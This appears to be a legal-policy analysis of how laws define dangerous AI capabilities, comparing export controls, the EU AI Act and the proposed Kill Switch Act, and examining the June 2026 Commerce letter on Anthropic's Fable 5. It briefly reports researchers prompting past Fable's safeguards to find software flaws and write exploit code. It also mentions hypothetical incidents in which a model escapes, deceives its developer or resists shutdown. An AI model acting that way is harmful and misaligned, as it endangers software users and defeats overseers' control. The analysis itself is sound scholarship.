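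Courts are much more likely to strike down restrictions on publishing research. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of secret data covered the article even though a journalist had written it. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the definition. Bomb design is a much narrower subject than "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of AI models, which describes a large part of computer science. Amodei's waiting period avoids most of this objection because it would limit what companies do with a new model but leave them free to publish what they learn.

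Reporting duties raise a milder version of the issue, since they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A duty to report that a model escaped or that somebody stole its weights should be easier to defend, because those reports are much more factual. Reporting that a model "deceived" its developer requires more of an opinion.

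The AI rulings of 2026 have mostly concerned images. In September a federal judge held that the First Amendment barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI-generated election images against a former state lawmaker and a political committee over a mailer (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*; Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The same month, xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

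Minnesota's win is weak evidence of how courts will read definitions. It was an early ruling on whether to suspend the law during the case, and Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a critical commentary, objects that the judge held it against xAI that the company waited almost three months to sue. Still, Minnesota's law is more relevant than Montana's to drafting a law on dangerous capabilities, because it regulated a tool for causing a particular injury, while Montana's regulated political messages.

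### Why export rules faced fewer of these tests

Export officials have written some very loose definitions, and courts have rarely interfered with them. One reason is that the 2018 export control act exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how people challenge them. The Bureau may invite comments on a proposed control, as it did for intrusion software in 2015, but it usually doesn't have to. A company also can't bring the ordinary lawsuit claiming that a rule is arbitrary. The exemption also covers the section of the Administrative Procedure Act on which *Loper Bright* rests.

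The exemption has limits. The act requires a comment period when the department uses its power to identify emerging technologies for control, and the department cited that power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, and a defendant in a criminal case can still dispute what a word means.

Even then, judges have been unsympathetic to exporters. In one prosecution over the sale to India of equipment that could help make rocket parts, the trial judge threw out the guilty verdicts because "specially designed" was too vague. An appeals court reinstated them in 2004. Criminal export cases require proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which largely addresses the complaint that a vague rule gives no fair warning.

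Judges also defer to the executive on national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected vagueness and free-speech challenges to a ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups, and gave weight to the government's judgement of the danger. Judges show the same deference to an official who says that a chip would help a foreign army.

A domestic AI statute would start without these advantages. If it directed the Department of Homeland Security to regulate how American companies run models in their own data centres, the ordinary procedures would apply, and any covered company could sue over each rule. Judges might defer to the government on whether a model could help build a weapon, but they would have less reason to defer on what "operator" means.

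Congress could write some of the exemptions into the new law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recommends this for model licensing and research classification, so that rules can keep pace with the technology. But Congress can't waive the constitutional requirements of fair notice and free speech. In his *Dimaya* opinion, Gorsuch rejected even the argument that the president's broad authority over foreign relations excuses a vague law. Courts have tolerated phrases such as "specially designed" partly because they appeared in the control lists, so they may be less tolerant of the same words in a new AI law.

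### Legal certainty in the EU

European courts address similar questions through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects. The EU's treaties also let legislators delegate power over only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and the law must state the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, and lets the Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The comparison stays current without an amendment, but a company can't apply it without knowing what its rivals' best models can do. Most of the certainty comes from the Act's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Changing the thresholds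 is probably a permissible use of delegated power, because the legislators chose the underlying test themselves. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can also block any change within three months, a period they can double.

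## Who should be able to change the definition, and how quickly?

The EU's arrangement, in which the Commission acts and legislators can veto, is one of several ways to keep a definition current.

| Mechanism | Who can start a change | How long it takes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | Any member government | Up to a year to reach the December meeting, then months or years for national rules | Every member must agree |
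| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, who must do it | 90 days after enactment, then yearly | Only two of the definitions can change |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | A rulemaking, then a vote | Congress must approve the rule |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Drafting, then three to six months of scrutiny | Thresholds and technical indicators only; legislators can veto |
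| California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology, by yearly recommendation | About a year for an ordinary bill | The legislature must pass a new law |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to | Fixed in advance | Officials or legislators can renew the old text unchanged |

### When legislators do nothing

In the EU, a new threshold takes effect unless legislators object, whereas under S. 2938 the old threshold would stay until Congress voted to change it. Even on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, cutting a compute threshold tenfold keeps it useful for only about two years, roughly the length of one Congress. An Energy Department proposal that waited that long for a vote would be out of date. But requiring a vote stops an agency from expanding its own authority, and it would defeat most claims that Congress had delegated too much.

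The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object. Either can revoke it sooner.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition. Most California bills take effect the January after they pass, so a change recommended in January 2027 would normally take effect in 2028 at the earliest. A bill passed by a two-thirds vote can take effect immediately.

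Wassenaar is slower still, because any one member government can block a change. Correcting the intrusion software entry took a second year of talks. Russia is a member and can block changes, although most other members have restricted exports to it since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that adopted the same controls. The consensus rule prevents any official from rewriting the list overnight, but it also lets a company avoid a stricter control if one member government is willing to block it.

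An expiry date forces regulators to review a definition. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes a holding category that the Bureau of Industry and Security has had since 2012 for unlisted items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Entries in this category, such as the 2020 control on satellite-imagery software, expire after one year, and the Bureau can normally renew them only while the United States is asking other governments to adopt the same control.

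An expiry date on a whole statute has worked less well. The main American export law lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its regulations in force until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, so the lapse did not force anyone to reconsider any of the definitions.

### A new definition every year

The Kill Switch Act would be the fastest of these systems on paper. The bill, as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Secretary to consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI in cyberwarfare or weapons, and how developers deploy their models and release the weights. The Secretary may consider any other factor that seems relevant. The only fixed limit is an exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use. One Secretary could extend the law to a rich laboratory with no sales, and the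 next could raise the revenue threshold until the law covered a single company.

The deadline also seems unrealistic. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was given a similar job in 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act told CISA to decide which cyberattacks companies must report, allowing two years for a proposed rule and another 18 months for the final one. In June, Khan (2026) wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan for a federal AI law, that there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after the act passed. The reporting duty starts only on the date set in the final rule, so the law's central requirement had not yet taken effect.

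Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA would have 90 days to publish a proposal, collect comments, answer them and issue a final rule. Missing the deadline would harm the definitions less than it did in the cyber law, because the bill's starting definitions would apply until the agency changed them. But companies would not have to report incidents until a rule required it, while the Secretary could order a shutdown without a rule. For a year or more, the government might be able to shut down a model without any company having to report incidents to it.

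Yearly changes would also be hard to plan around, because a developer might start designing a model under one definition and release it under another. A statute could reduce this problem by applying each new definition only to training runs that begin after its publication.

### Eighteen days without a definition

In June 2026 the Commerce Department skipped the definition altogether and named two products.

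Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable was meant for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

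David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets this government account beside the company's. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

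The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### How the catch-all worked

Commerce relied on a catch-all control, section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. The text that BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, publishes works in three steps:

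1. An exporter needs a licence for any item covered by the regulations, even one on no list, if it knows that the item is going to military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries.
2. If the exporter doesn't know this but the Bureau sees an "unacceptable risk" of it, the Bureau can notify the company that specific exports need a licence. The notice may be private.
3. The Bureau reviews any application with a presumption of refusal.

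Exporters call the private notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, often before publishing a general rule. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the Bureau is using them more and more, and names Nvidia as an earlier recipient.

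Commerce's other legal ground was the section on emerging technologies in the 2018 export control act. It requires the President to run a regular process, involving several departments, to identify the relevant technologies. Commerce can then control them, and the act allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (govinfo).

The identification process has a poor record. Commerce collected comments on which technologies should count in January 2019 and August 2020, then took no further action before a congressional commission criticised the delay, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. In June 2026 Commerce used the interim power, by letter, on a technology that no published list had identified. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler,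 told Congress the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about letters under the catch-all rule, but his claim is harder to reconcile with the emerging-technology section, which depends on an interagency process.

### Did anything leave the country?

A customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

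The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that some answers are themselves controlled information because they help people build hacking tools, though the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

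The letter also covered far more people than its stated reason did. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the licence requirement applied to Canadians and Germans too. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What the letter did well and badly

Naming two products avoids the drafting problem that ruined the intrusion software entry. It was clear which models the letter covered, and Anthropic could not have trimmed them to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

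It was also fast. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, sets out the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. That is reasonable if the danger is real, because an attacker could use a model during the months it would take to make a public rule. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

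The facts behind the letter are disputed. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test, older and weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls. Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

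If Commerce had needed a written criterion, it would have had to explain what Fable could do that Kimi could not. Any criterion faithful to Amazon's evidence would have covered nearly every leading model or none. With the letter, the department did not have to make that choice, so the letter could be too narrow, by leaving comparable models alone, as well as too broad.

A public rule can also take effect quickly. BIS (2026) released its rule on renting AI chips through foreign data centres on 15 November, and it was in force four days later. The text must have taken much longer to write, so a letter is still quicker in an emergency. But the rule gave every data centre operator the same published terms. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could follow its letter with an entry in BIS's one-year holding category, once the department has worked out which technical features of a model concern it.

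### A settlement in private

On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

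Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers whose businesses had lost the models had no part in the talks. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. This restriction now affects programmers everywhere, though they couldn't see the negotiation that led to it. Nor does it show other developers what they would have to do to keep their own models on sale.

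Anthropic said on 12 June that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the lack of such a process.

### Releases since June

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet at the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

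The Center, which is close to the Democrats, calls this licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to the same view. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

OpenAI agreed to the limit, so the GPT-5.6 case alone doesn't prove compulsion, but officials' later statements have removed much of the doubt. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

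The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information. The order also called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may therefore learn that its model is covered only when an official tells it, so even if the secret definition fits the technology well, it gives developers no advance notice.

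### Discretion, capture and politics

Officials have good reasons to want discretion. Published limits go out of date and encourage people to work around them, and some of the evidence about cyberattacks is secret. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, but this overlooks that the choice is also between public rules and private ones.

Khan argues that an "adaptive" institution inevitably has discretion, and that whoever knows most about the technology can influence the institution continuously. Commerce had this problem in 2002, when it relied on the computer industry's own faulty forecast to raise a limit. The gap in knowledge is larger in AI. Anthropic has promised the government staff, computing power and test methods for evaluating models like its own, and under OpenAI's plan, federal testers would develop their measures of self-improvement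 with the companies they test. Without the companies' help, the testers would know too little. Khan recommends that agencies publish proposed changes, take comments from everyone and give reasons.

Political use is a separate danger, and the June case shows why people suspect it. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Michael, who said Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, is also responsible for the government's relations with the AI laboratories. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But when the reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell a justified order from a vindictive one. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a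 laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may output.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to determine that a defined incident had occurred, consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and report any order and its grounds to Congress. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable. The bill also lists milder measures than a shutdown, which would help with the gap that Rasser (2026) identifies in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

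However, the bill would probably not have applied in June, although its sponsor cites that case as a reason to pass it. The bill excludes tests, and Amazon's researchers were testing the model. Fable also did what they asked, so it was not hiding anything or resisting a shutdown. An official who received the same report under the bill would find no covered incident and would probably use an export letter again. The bill also sets no end date for shutdown orders.

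The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The proposal would be stronger if each order expired after, say, 30 days unless the agency published a reason that applied equally to every model with the same abilities. An agency could still name a model and act the same evening. Everything Commerce did in June took 18 days, so it would have fit within that limit, but Commerce would have had to write a definition to go further.
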